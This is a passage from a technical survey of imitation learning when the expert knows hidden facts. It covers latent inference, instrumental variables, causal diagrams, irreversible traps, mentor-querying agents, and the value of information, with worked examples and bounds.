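Recurrence is a strong assumption, and skilled experts are especially likely to violate it. A good driver, for example, does not repeatedly get into the same skid and try a different steering angle each time. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that without recurrence, the learner can generally only approximate the likelihoods from the states and actions it has seen.

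### Whether interaction is necessary

The theorem appears to contradict Swamy and colleagues, who write that interaction with the environment is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and latching. But their proofs show only that a learner can't rely on predicting the expert well on the expert's own episodes. They don't rule out every other way of using the same recordings.

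Vuorio and colleagues' procedure is not designed to predict the recorded actions as accurately as possible. After a failed first pull in the bandit, for example, it repeats the arm less often than the recorded expert does. A training method that selected policies by their accuracy on the recordings would reject the better policy.

The learner therefore doesn't need to interact during training if every recording covers every state and action. When the recordings don't show what some actions do, as in the bandit whose expert pulls only one arm, the learner needs either stronger assumptions or its own experience. Whether or not the recordings are complete, it still has to infer the current episode's latent during deployment.

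### Labelling the recordings with a learned latent

For cases without recurrence, Vuorio and colleagues developed a practical algorithm that lets the learner practise in the environment but never consults the expert. It trains three neural networks. An inference network turns a history into a belief about a learned latent $\hat\theta$, a dynamics network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and $\hat\theta$, and a policy network chooses an action from the state and $\hat\theta$. Each round of training has four steps:

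1. The learner acts in an environment with a randomly drawn latent that it can't see.
2. The inference and dynamics networks train on the resulting transitions.
3. The inference network labels each expert recording with a value of $\hat\theta$.
4. The policy network clones the expert's actions, with the state and the label as input.

In the second step, the two networks together maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \hat\theta)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\phi(\hat\theta \mid h_t)\,\|\,q_\phi(\hat\theta \mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

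Here $q_\phi$ is the inference network's belief and $p_\psi$ is the dynamics network's prediction. The first term rewards beliefs that help predict the next state. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, uses the relative entropy $D_{\text{KL}}$ to penalise large changes of belief from one step to the next. This is a form of *variational inference*, which fits an approximate belief when the exact one is too hard to compute.

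In the second step, as in counterfactual teaching, the learner generates the data by acting without knowing the latent, so the inference network learns to rely on the transitions. Training the network on the expert's recordings instead would bring back self-delusion.

Cloning is safe if the labels identify the latent, because the policy network then learns what the expert does for a given latent and no longer has to guess the latent from previous actions. When deployed, the learner alternates between updating its belief about the latent and acting on that belief. Vuorio and colleagues describe drawing a value of $\hat\theta$ from the belief at each step, although in practice they used the belief's mean and found little difference.

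The method fails if the latent affects the expert's choices but not the transitions, as in the drinks example, because training then doesn't require the inference network to encode the latent.

Vuorio and colleagues also describe a version that needs no environment. It learns a dynamics model and a policy from the recordings, then trains a separate inference network on simulated episodes whose actions are chosen without the latent. This is harder in practice because the simulated episodes are only as good as the learned dynamics.

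### How well the method worked

Vuorio and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the five-armed bandit, in episodes of 100 steps, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The learned policy closely matched the exact interventional policy on the expert's episodes and on its own. The algorithm needed more training than cloning did, and it also needed the exploration data.

The next experiments used three simulated control tasks, with five or six runs per method. DAgger served as the upper limit because its expert also corrects ordinary compounding errors.

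| Task | What only the expert knows | Source of noise | Result compared with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Whether the left and right engine controls are swapped | 15% of actions replaced by random ones | Matched |
| HalfCheetah | The target speed | Signal for "too fast" or "too slow" randomised 20% of the time | Matched |
| AntGoal | The position of the goal | Random error in the goal's measured distance and direction | Came close |

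The method clearly outperformed cloning on all three. On AntGoal, the robot cannot tell from a single noisy measurement which way to run, so it may set off in the wrong direction. Vuorio and colleagues suggest that DAgger did better there because its expert can show the robot how to recover when that happens.

For these control tasks, the algorithm was changed in two ways. The dynamics network learns to predict several steps ahead, and the policy network receives the label inferred from the steps so far instead of the label for the whole recording. The second change improved performance but weakens the theoretical argument, because the label is uncertain early in a recording, while the expert's choices already depend on the true latent. In the bandit, a policy trained this way would, like a clone, learn to repeat an arm after a failed first pull as often as the expert does. The good results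 on the control tasks are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

Adversarial imitation, which also needs no expert on call, did much worse than the new method. It beat cloning on LunarLander but did worse than cloning on the other two tasks, even though it collected four times as many episodes between updates. It also failed on the bandit. Vuorio and colleagues explain that the bandit's expert chooses at random, whereas a deterministic policy can always maximise the discriminator's reward. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for reward matching depends on training finding an approximate equilibrium in the game between the policy and the discriminator, and here it evidently did not.

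Vuorio and colleagues found that cloning with memory did as well as DAgger when the speed signal was free of noise. The clones in Swamy and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment may therefore have failed partly because they had only 25 demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues added noise to the signal to make sure that their own experiment tested the effect of the latent.

The algorithm does not address recordings that cover too few situations, which is the problem DAgger was designed to solve. It also requires the latent to stay fixed, whereas a real drive may pass through stretches of road with different conditions.

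### Noise that the expert cannot see either

Disturbances that nobody observed can also make recordings misleading. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers both these disturbances and facts known only to the expert in one framework, and lets the hidden facts change during an episode. In its airline pricing example, the staff who set profit margins know about seasons and events that the data leaves out. The recorded prices also include fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know when they set the margins.

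Let $z_t$ be what the expert knows at step $t$ and $w_t$ the noise, which averages to zero. The recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_{\text{exp}}(s_t, z_t) + w_t.$$

A clone that uses the history learns the average recorded action given that history, $\mathbb{E}[\pi_{\text{exp}}(s_t, z_t) \mid h_t] + \mathbb{E}[w_t \mid h_t]$. The second term is an error. It isn't zero, because earlier noise related to $w_t$ influenced the states and actions in the history.

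Shao and colleagues remove this error by assuming that the noise at one step is independent of the noise $k$ steps earlier. The history up to step $t-k$ then says nothing about the current noise but still helps to predict the current state. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. The desired policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns a model that continues an old history by $k$ steps. It then fits the policy to these generated continuations, in which the noise no longer links the history to the action. It needs neither an environment nor an expert on call, and it has the guarantee

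$$J(\pi_{\text{exp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

In this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error in the condition above, and $\nu$ measures how weak the instrument is. The instrument gets weaker as $k$ grows. The constant $c$ depends on the distribution of the noise, and $\delta$ measures how far the history in the expert's episodes is from revealing what the expert knows.

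This guarantee does not solve the problem of self-delusion. The target policy averages the expert's action given the whole recorded history, including the expert's past actions. Without noise, the method's target is therefore exactly what cloning with history learns, the average action of the conditional policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed $T$, so over 500 steps the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.001. $\delta$ is much larger than that when the expert knows something at the first step that the history doesn't yet show.

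This difference can be easy to miss because the terms are similar. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, which presents the same framework, attributes "causal delusions" to noise that the expert can't observe, whereas the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe comes from facts that the expert knows.

The method works well when noise is the main obstacle. Shao and colleagues trained imitators on 40 recordings of 500 steps each, in a simulated ticket market and three robot tasks with changing target speeds. DML-IL earned the highest rewards of the imitators they compared. Cloning failed with or without history, and in the ticket market it did little better than random pricing. An earlier method that corrected for noise but ignored the expert's extra knowledge earned rewards between the two. When $k$ reached 20 in the ticket market, DML-IL lost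 most of its advantage over the earlier method, because there was little information about current demand in a history that old.

The user must supply $k$ or an upper limit for it, and in general no test can confirm the value directly. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, address part of this with a test for valid instruments when a hidden variable affects actions over several steps. They then learn the policy either with a simulator or from recordings alone.

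### Using a known causal diagram

Another line of work assumes that the designer knows the causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which others, even if some of them are hidden. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the goal of performing at least as well as the expert and describes conditions under which ordinary cloning achieves it. The designer uses the diagram to choose which observed variables the clone takes as input.

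Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to long robot tasks. In one, a four-legged robot walks through a maze in a wind that the learner can't observe and that disturbs its compass reading. In the recordings, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns, so an ordinary clone uses it and walks into walls when the wind changes. The causal diagram shows that the compass has no effect on the expert's actions or on the outcome, so the learner should ignore it.

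Even with the right inputs, a clone fell short of the expert in long episodes. It reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps, and 71% in a large maze, where they took about 700. With a humanoid robot, whose runs took more than 1,000 steps, it reached 31%. Adversarial imitation with the same inputs reached 85%, 13% and 0% in the same three settings.

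Tagor and colleagues therefore combined the chosen inputs with two methods based on reinforcement learning. One gives a reward of 1 for every recorded step and 0 for every step the learner takes itself, then trains the learner to maximise the total. The new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while imitators that ignored the causal diagram almost always failed. Tagor and colleagues call the methods "off-policy" because they reuse stored data, but the learner must still collect some of that data by acting in the environment.

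The learner uses only a sliding window of recent steps to keep the computation manageable. This is justified if variables influence one another only over a limited time. A latent variable that stays fixed for a whole episode fits this assumption poorly. If the first five steps showed that the moon lander's engine controls were swapped, a short window would no longer include those steps by step 400, and the learner would have to infer the swap again from recent ones.

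## What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

The convergence theorem for the Bayesian control rule compares the imitator with the expert in situations the imitator has reached by its own actions. If the imitator has reached a hopeless situation, matching the expert there does little good.

### A door that locks

Suppose an episode begins in front of two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a room that gives no reward, and each door locks permanently behind the agent. Only the expert knows which room gives the reward. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the imitator picks a door at random.

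Whichever room it enters, the imitator learns the latent at once. From the second step on, its belief is correct and its policy is the expert's. But in half of all episodes it is in the wrong room, where the expert couldn't earn anything either. The expert earns $T$ and the imitator $T/2$ on average, so

$$\text{AIG}(\pi, T) = \frac{1}{T}\left(T - \frac{T}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } T.$$

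Longer episodes don't help. DAgger and counterfactual teaching don't help either, because the expert's answers at the doors average out to 50/50. The recoverability constant $H$ grows with $T$, as in the cliff example, so the on-policy bound doesn't help.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the same choice without an expert the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that learns only by trying can't be sure of a high reward in this problem, whatever method it uses.

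### Losses that an average hides

When mistakes can be undone, the average gap may go to zero while the mistakes continue forever. In the earlier bandit with a safe arm and a second arm that only the expert knows to be bad, the imitator pulls the bad arm less and less often. But its belief doesn't change between these pulls, so it will eventually pull the bad arm again.

The imitator makes roughly eight of these pulls in the first million steps, and they have a negligible effect on the average reward. But suppose each pull of the bad arm also has a 1% chance of wrecking the machine. Eight pulls carry a risk of about 8%, and an imitator that runs forever will eventually wreck the machine.

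In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore reject the average as a measure of safety. They require the total probability of a catastrophe over the run to go to zero as the run's planned length grows.

An episode can also be too short for the limit to matter. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one known arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of $n$ other arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose $n = 100$ and the known arm gives 0.99. The expert knows the best arm and always pulls it. An imitator that follows the interventional policy tries the 100 unknown arms in random order until it finds the best one, which takes 49.5 failed pulls on average.

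| Episode length | Average gap of the imitator | Average gap if it always pulls the known arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Imitating the expert works better than pulling the known arm only in episodes of more than 4,950 steps. The imitator never pulls the known arm even in shorter episodes, because the expert never does.

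### Gaps that never close

More time doesn't help the imitator if its observations carry no information about the latent. In the five-armed bandit of Swamy and colleagues, this happens when the feedback is wrong exactly half the time. If the expert always pulls the right arm, the imitator pulls it only one time in five, so its average gap from the expert stays at 0.8.

A latent that changes during the episode has a similar effect, even with perfect feedback. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and before each step there is a 5% chance that they swap. The expert sees every swap. After each pull, the imitator knows which arm was right at that step, but not whether the arms will swap before the next one. Earlier pulls add no information about this, so no rule that uses only the history can err less than 5% of the time. The interventional policy errs 9.5% of the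 time because it picks the less likely arm in 5% of its pulls.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

An imitator that can never fully match the expert has to make some mistakes, and some do far more harm than others. Suppose a car's sensors are so limited that it must misjudge either 1% of bends on a cliff road or 10% of bends on a meadow road. If both kinds of bend are equally common, cloning trains the car to make the cliff mistakes, because there are fewer of them. The expert never drove off the cliff, so the recordings don't show how harmful that would be. The learner has to find out by driving, preferably in a simulator.

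*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for this situation. *Misspecification* means that no policy available to the learner equals the expert's. It can result from a hidden latent or from a difference in bodies, since a humanoid robot can't copy every human movement. The resulting error doesn't shrink with more demonstrations or more computation.

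The learner doesn't know the true reward, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues have it prepare for the worst one in a class $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; J(\pi_{\text{exp}}, r) - J(\pi, r).$$

If the learner knows how the environment works, it can compare all pairs of available policies and choose one whose states and actions come close to the expert's. This needs few demonstrations but requires too many comparisons to be practical for neural networks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 lower bound by Jia and colleagues showing that there is no general shortcut. A learner may need about as many queries as there are policies, of which there can be $2^T$, even if it can query the future reward each action would bring under the expert's policy.

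Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that starts the learner's practice runs in states from the expert's demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations and $k$ rounds of training, it satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{exp}}) - J(\bar\pi) \le T\,\epsilon_\Pi + T^2\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{k}}.$$

More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first. The quantity $\epsilon_\Pi$ is the difference between the best one-step improvement that the available policies offer and the best that any choice of actions would offer. It is averaged over the expert's states, for the worst-case current policy and reward function. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total gap can't exceed $T$, and the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is below 1.

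Practice from the expert's states is wasted if the learner can't reach them. A robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get that high by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from a weaker policy that the learner could carry out. In one test, they blocked the expert's route through a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, and it learned better when it started from states it could reach than from the expert's. The method needs a simulator that can put the robot into any chosen state, so the robot can't get permanently stuck during practice.

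### Optimal from wherever the agent is

Outside a simulator, the learner cannot undo its mistakes. The most general theory of this case concerns agents that see their rewards but know almost nothing about the environment. It also applies to imitators, since many of these agents use posterior sampling.

Leike and colleagues measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best informed policy from the first step on. For posterior sampling, they prove that regret divided by time goes to zero if the environment is recoverable and the agent's discounting is well behaved. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the best achievable discounted future reward after history $h_t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment is recoverable in their sense if

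$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V^*(h_t)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V^*(h_t)]\,\Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here the worst possible policy acts until time $t$, and the best policy $\pi^*$ then takes over. The condition requires the result to end up almost as good as following $\pi^*$ from the start. In the two-door example, the difference stays at 1.

The condition is hard to meet when the agent has a fixed discount factor. Such an agent always looks equally far ahead, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on. If the agent gradually looks further ahead, any environment with finitely many states meets the condition as long as the agent can get from each state to every other.

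Without recoverability, Leike and colleagues can guarantee only *asymptotic optimality*. This compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so once the agent has gone through the wrong door, every action counts as optimal. They warn that this guarantee gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them in case they contain something valuable.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents whose future reward converges, with probability 1, to the best achievable in every environment a computer program could simulate. Leike and colleagues had left open whether such agents exist, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructed one that looks a bounded distance ahead.

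The proof applies to any risky course of action that the agent has tried a few times without benefit. Some conceivable environment has always behaved just like the real one so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, and it can't tell the two apart without another try. So it has to try again, and the same argument applies after each failure.

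If each try has at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $m$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that limit is about 37% for 1,000 tries and 0.005% for 10,000. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself.

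Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. They add that their conclusion also holds without this assumption for the known agents of this kind, though it is slightly weaker for the posterior sampling agent of Leike and colleagues.

An imitator with a short list of hypotheses is in less danger because it does not have to consider every conceivable environment. It tries only actions that the expert would take under some hypothesis it still finds plausible. But it may open the wrong door, because that door is the right one under the other hypothesis.

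An agent can also stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, but it may then never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor instead. Their agent, Mentee, usually maximises its expected reward, but hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that this probability goes to zero and that Mentee's future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

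Mentee was tested in a simulated grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and than three agents that explored on their own, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is safe, but Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on a wrong belief.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

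Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same idea to pure imitation, without rewards and without resets. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. It updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose, so it never mistakes its own actions for evidence. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. It goes down the list from the heaviest model and takes a model seriously if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones.
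2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these serious models gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

If one serious model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the imitator goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. At the two doors, one model always goes left and the other always goes right, so both minimums are zero and the imitator is certain to ask. The demonstrator, who knows the latent, then opens the correct door, so one question removes the gap of one half.

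Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $w$ the initial weight of the correct model. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking goes to zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely. With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the correct model is always among the serious ones. In that case, the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's.

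They also prove that events the demonstrator would make very unlikely remain unlikely when the imitator acts. As long as the correct model is among the serious models, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's, and asking the demonstrator can add at most the demonstrator's probability again. So no action becomes more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. Over $t$ steps, an event can become at most $2^t$ times as likely.

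The theorem replaces this factor with a bound that grows more slowly over time, but its constants are enormous. With two actions, $w = 0.1$, and $\alpha = 0.01$, the theorem is informative over 100 steps only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-7{,}400}$. It improves on the simple argument only after more than a billion steps. The bound on questions is just as loose, because it allows a question at each of the first 504 million steps.

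The imitator asked much less in a simulation. It took over from an employee who chose restaurants for three demanding clients, and it started with about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, or about one for every 25 restaurant requests, and none of the clients left.

The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's policy is on the imitator's list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The designer must also set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and choosing a smaller $\alpha$ to be safe raises the bound on the number of questions, which grows with $1/\alpha^3$. The result on unlikely events further assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Finally, the demonstrator must stay available,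 because the imitator cannot predict when it will next need to ask.

### How rarely an agent can ask

Later work tries to avoid assuming a list that contains the exact truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that some other assumption is needed. Without one, an agent that asks its mentor questions ever more rarely is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They also assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's own and its rate of questions both go to zero.

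A latent variable can break this assumption. For example, advice about a dry stretch of road is dangerous on an icy one that looks the same. The description of the situation has to include enough history to tell the two roads apart.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, without resets. Their agent asks the mentor for help when it hasn't seen the mentor take the action it is considering in a sufficiently similar situation. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 questions in a million steps for $n = 2$, but more than 500,000 for $n = 10$.

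Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to agents that see their rewards in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, $-L$. Once the agent is used to good rewards, anything new could therefore gain it little and lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times to explore. They prove that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor at all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, whereas the earlier theory of Mentee gave no rate. The optimising part of the agent also never triggers a simple kind of event unless a mentor has already triggered it.

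Control passes to the agent slowly. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, random handovers alone would leave a mentor in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps. The performance result also compares the agent with the mentors only from the agent's current situation onward, so it doesn't count damage already done.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. In the two-door example, declining is a good choice if the room behind the wrong door gives a reward of −100 per step. But if that room gives zero reward, an agent that never opens a door does no better than one that opens the wrong door.

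## Why a faithful imitator explores slowly

An imitator with no mentor to ask must discover the latent through its own actions. The interventional policy updates correctly on the results of those actions, but it doesn't choose actions in order to learn. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the policy that "identifies the latent as fast as possible". As a result, the imitator takes a few extra steps in some tasks and permanently loses half of the reward in others.

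### Only actions that some expert would take

The interventional policy is equivalent in behaviour to posterior sampling. At each step, the imitator in effect draws a latent from its belief and does what the expert would do if that latent were true. A network trained by counterfactual teaching may never compute a belief or draw a latent, but if its training succeeded, it chooses actions with the same probabilities as if it did.

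If every expert takes the best action for its latent, the imitator takes each action with the probability that it is best. This can be a sensible way to explore. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a bandit in which one arm has paid out on 60% of a thousand pulls and another on 40% of a thousand. A third arm's payout rate is also estimated at 40%, but the agent has pulled it only a few times. Posterior sampling pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never pulls the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, but it keeps testing the third because that arm could still turn out to be better.

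The imitator only takes actions that an expert would take under some latent that is still possible. A fully informed expert has nothing to find out, so it never takes an action only for the information. Its imitator therefore never does either, even when it is very uncertain.

The imitator also redraws the latent at every step, which delays it further when the evidence lies several steps away, as in the streak task. Russo and colleagues place an agent in the middle of a line, $N$ steps from each end. One end gives a reward, and the agent gets $N$ steps per attempt before it returns to the middle. With $N = 10$, an agent that redraws at every step moves left or right at random and reaches an end in one attempt out of 512 on average. An agent that draws once per attempt and keeps to that choice reaches an end the first time, and then knows where the reward is.

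### One action that reveals the answer

Commitment doesn't help if no expert takes the useful action. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that has arms $1$ to $k$ and an extra action, 0. The latent $\theta$ is the number of the best arm, and each arm is equally likely to be the best. The best arm always pays 1 and the other arms pay nothing. Action 0 pays $1/(2\theta)$, so a single payout identifies the best arm. But action 0 never pays more than 1/2, so an expert who knows $\theta$ never takes it.

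Let $k = 100$. As in the earlier bandit with 100 unknown arms, the imitator tries the arms in random order and needs 50.5 tries on average to find the best one. An agent that starts with action 0 can identify the best arm after one step.

| Episode length | Average reward per step, imitator | Average reward per step, action 0 first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
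| 10,000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Both columns go to 1, so both agents match the expert in the limit. On average, the imitator loses a total of 49.5 units of reward, and the other agent loses 0.97. With a million arms, the imitator would need about 500,000 tries to find the right one, while action 0 would still reveal it in one try.

Under the Bayesian control rule, the imitator has a correct model of the environment for every hypothesis, including the reward for action 0. It could work out that observing this reward would identify the best arm, but its policy never uses this fact.

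### A sign beside the two doors

In the bandit, the imitator eventually catches up, but it does not if its first guess is final, as with the two doors that lock behind the agent. Now suppose a sign next to the doors names the correct one. Reading it reduces the agent's reward by $c$ units, including any reward lost to the time it takes.

An agent that reads the sign and then goes through the right door earns $T - c$. An agent that guesses earns $T/2$ on average, so reading is better when $c < T/2$. In an episode of $T = 1{,}000$ steps with a reading penalty of $c = 5$, the reader earns 5 less than the expert, and the guesser earns 500 less on average. The reader's gap per step is $c/T$, which goes to zero as episodes get longer, while the guesser's stays at one half.

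The expert already knows which door is correct, so reading the sign would only incur a penalty of $c$. None of the recordings show the expert doing so, and a thousand times as many wouldn't either.

Asking the expert during training doesn't solve the problem. If the learner happened to read the sign, the expert would point to the door the sign named, and the learner could learn to follow signs. But when the learner reaches the doors without reading the sign, the expert points to a door, never to the sign. The logarithmic loss therefore pushes the probability of reading towards zero, so better training gives the learner fewer chances to learn to follow signs.

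### Learning the expert's values instead of its choices

An expert's choice shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. In robotics, the expert is often a planning program with a complete map, which can compute this difference. Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, call such an expert a *clairvoyant oracle*. During training, the learner acts up to a random step and then takes a random action. The oracle returns the total future reward that would follow if it took over from there. This is the expert's Q-function, $Q^{\text{exp}}(s, a, \theta)$, and training looks for the policy that maximises

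$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^{\text{exp}}(s_t, \pi(h_t), \theta)\big].$$

Choudhury and colleagues prove a lemma about the result. Consider all the training situations in which the learner has the same history $h_t$. It can't tell them apart, so it must take the same action in all of them. As in counterfactual teaching, the latents in these situations occur in the proportions $p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t)$. The average value of an action over these situations is therefore its average under the current belief, and the best the learner can do is

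$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t)\, Q^{\text{exp}}(s_t, a, \theta).$$

Imitating a clairvoyant oracle, which knows the latent, is equivalent to imitating an imaginary oracle that has only the learner's history and averages the clairvoyant oracle's values over its belief about the latent. Choudhury and colleagues call this imaginary oracle a *hallucinating oracle*, and its rule is known in planning research as *QMDP*. In their training algorithm, the clairvoyant oracle controls some of the steps in early rounds, which lets information about the latent into the history, but its share of the steps shrinks by a constant factor each round.

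Averaging values can work better than averaging choices. In the earlier example of a door worth 2 and a door worth 1, each equally likely to be correct, the doors' average values are 1 and 0.5. The QMDP rule always opens the more valuable door and earns 1 on average, while a student that copies the teacher's choices earns 0.75.

But QMDP puts no value on information. To see why, split an action's value into its immediate reward and what comes later. QMDP estimates what comes later by averaging the expert's future reward $V^{\text{exp}}(s', \theta)$ over the latents. The next observation may change the belief a great deal, but averaged over all possible observations, the new belief equals the old one. The later part is therefore

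$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h_{t+1})\,V^{\text{exp}}(s_{t+1}, \theta)\Big] = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{exp}}(s_{t+1}, \theta) \mid \theta\big].$$

The right-hand side uses only the old belief, so two actions get the same value if they give the same reward and lead to states that are equally good for the expert, even if one reveals the latent and the other reveals nothing. Choudhury and colleagues describe the rule as assuming that any next action will remove all uncertainty.

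In the 100-armed example, QMDP starts with action 0 only because its average reward over the possible latents is 0.026, compared with 0.01 for each ordinary arm. If action 0's reward were a hundredth as large, it would reveal just as much about the latent, but QMDP would choose an ordinary arm instead.

In the sign example, QMDP can do much worse than guessing if the agent can also wait in front of the doors, which loses one step's reward. With 1,000 steps left, and if reading the sign reduces the reward by 5, QMDP values going through a door at 500, reading the sign at 995 and waiting at 999, because it assumes that the agent will know the right door at the next step whatever it does now. The agent therefore waits, learns nothing, and keeps waiting for the same reason until two steps are left, earning about 1 unit of reward in total. An imitator that copied the expert's choices would have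 guessed and earned 500 on average. If the agent couldn't wait, QMDP would choose to read the sign, but it would also choose to read a blank sign if that reduced the reward by the same amount.

More training doesn't correct any of this. Choudhury and colleagues guarantee the learner's performance relative to the hallucinating oracle, and additional data only brings the learner closer to that oracle.

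### Putting a price on information

The Bayes-optimal policy values what comes later by what the agent itself will be able to do with its new belief:

$$V^*(h_t) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V^*(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a\big].$$

An agent with a more accurate belief can make better choices, so an informative observation raises $V^*$ on average. In front of the two doors, waiting leaves the belief at 50/50, so it gains nothing. Reading the sign is worth $T - c$, and the Bayes-optimal agent reads it exactly when $c$ is below $T/2$.

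$V^*$ is hard to compute because it depends on every history that could follow. Russo and Van Roy (2017) note in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that it is generally infeasible even to store the optimal policy, let alone compute it.

Russo and Van Roy propose a rule that looks only one step ahead but pays for information. Let $\Delta_t(\pi)$ be the reward that the agent expects to lose at this step, compared with the best action, if it chooses according to $\pi$. Let $g_t(\pi)$ be the information it expects to gain about which action is best, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of its belief. *Information-directed sampling* chooses the action probabilities that minimise

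$$\Psi_t(\pi) = \frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}.$$

With 100 arms, pulling an ordinary arm loses 0.99 on average and gives about 0.08 bits, for a ratio of about 12. Action 0 loses 0.97 and gives all 6.6 bits of missing information, for a ratio of about 0.14. The rule therefore takes action 0 first and pulls the best arm after that.

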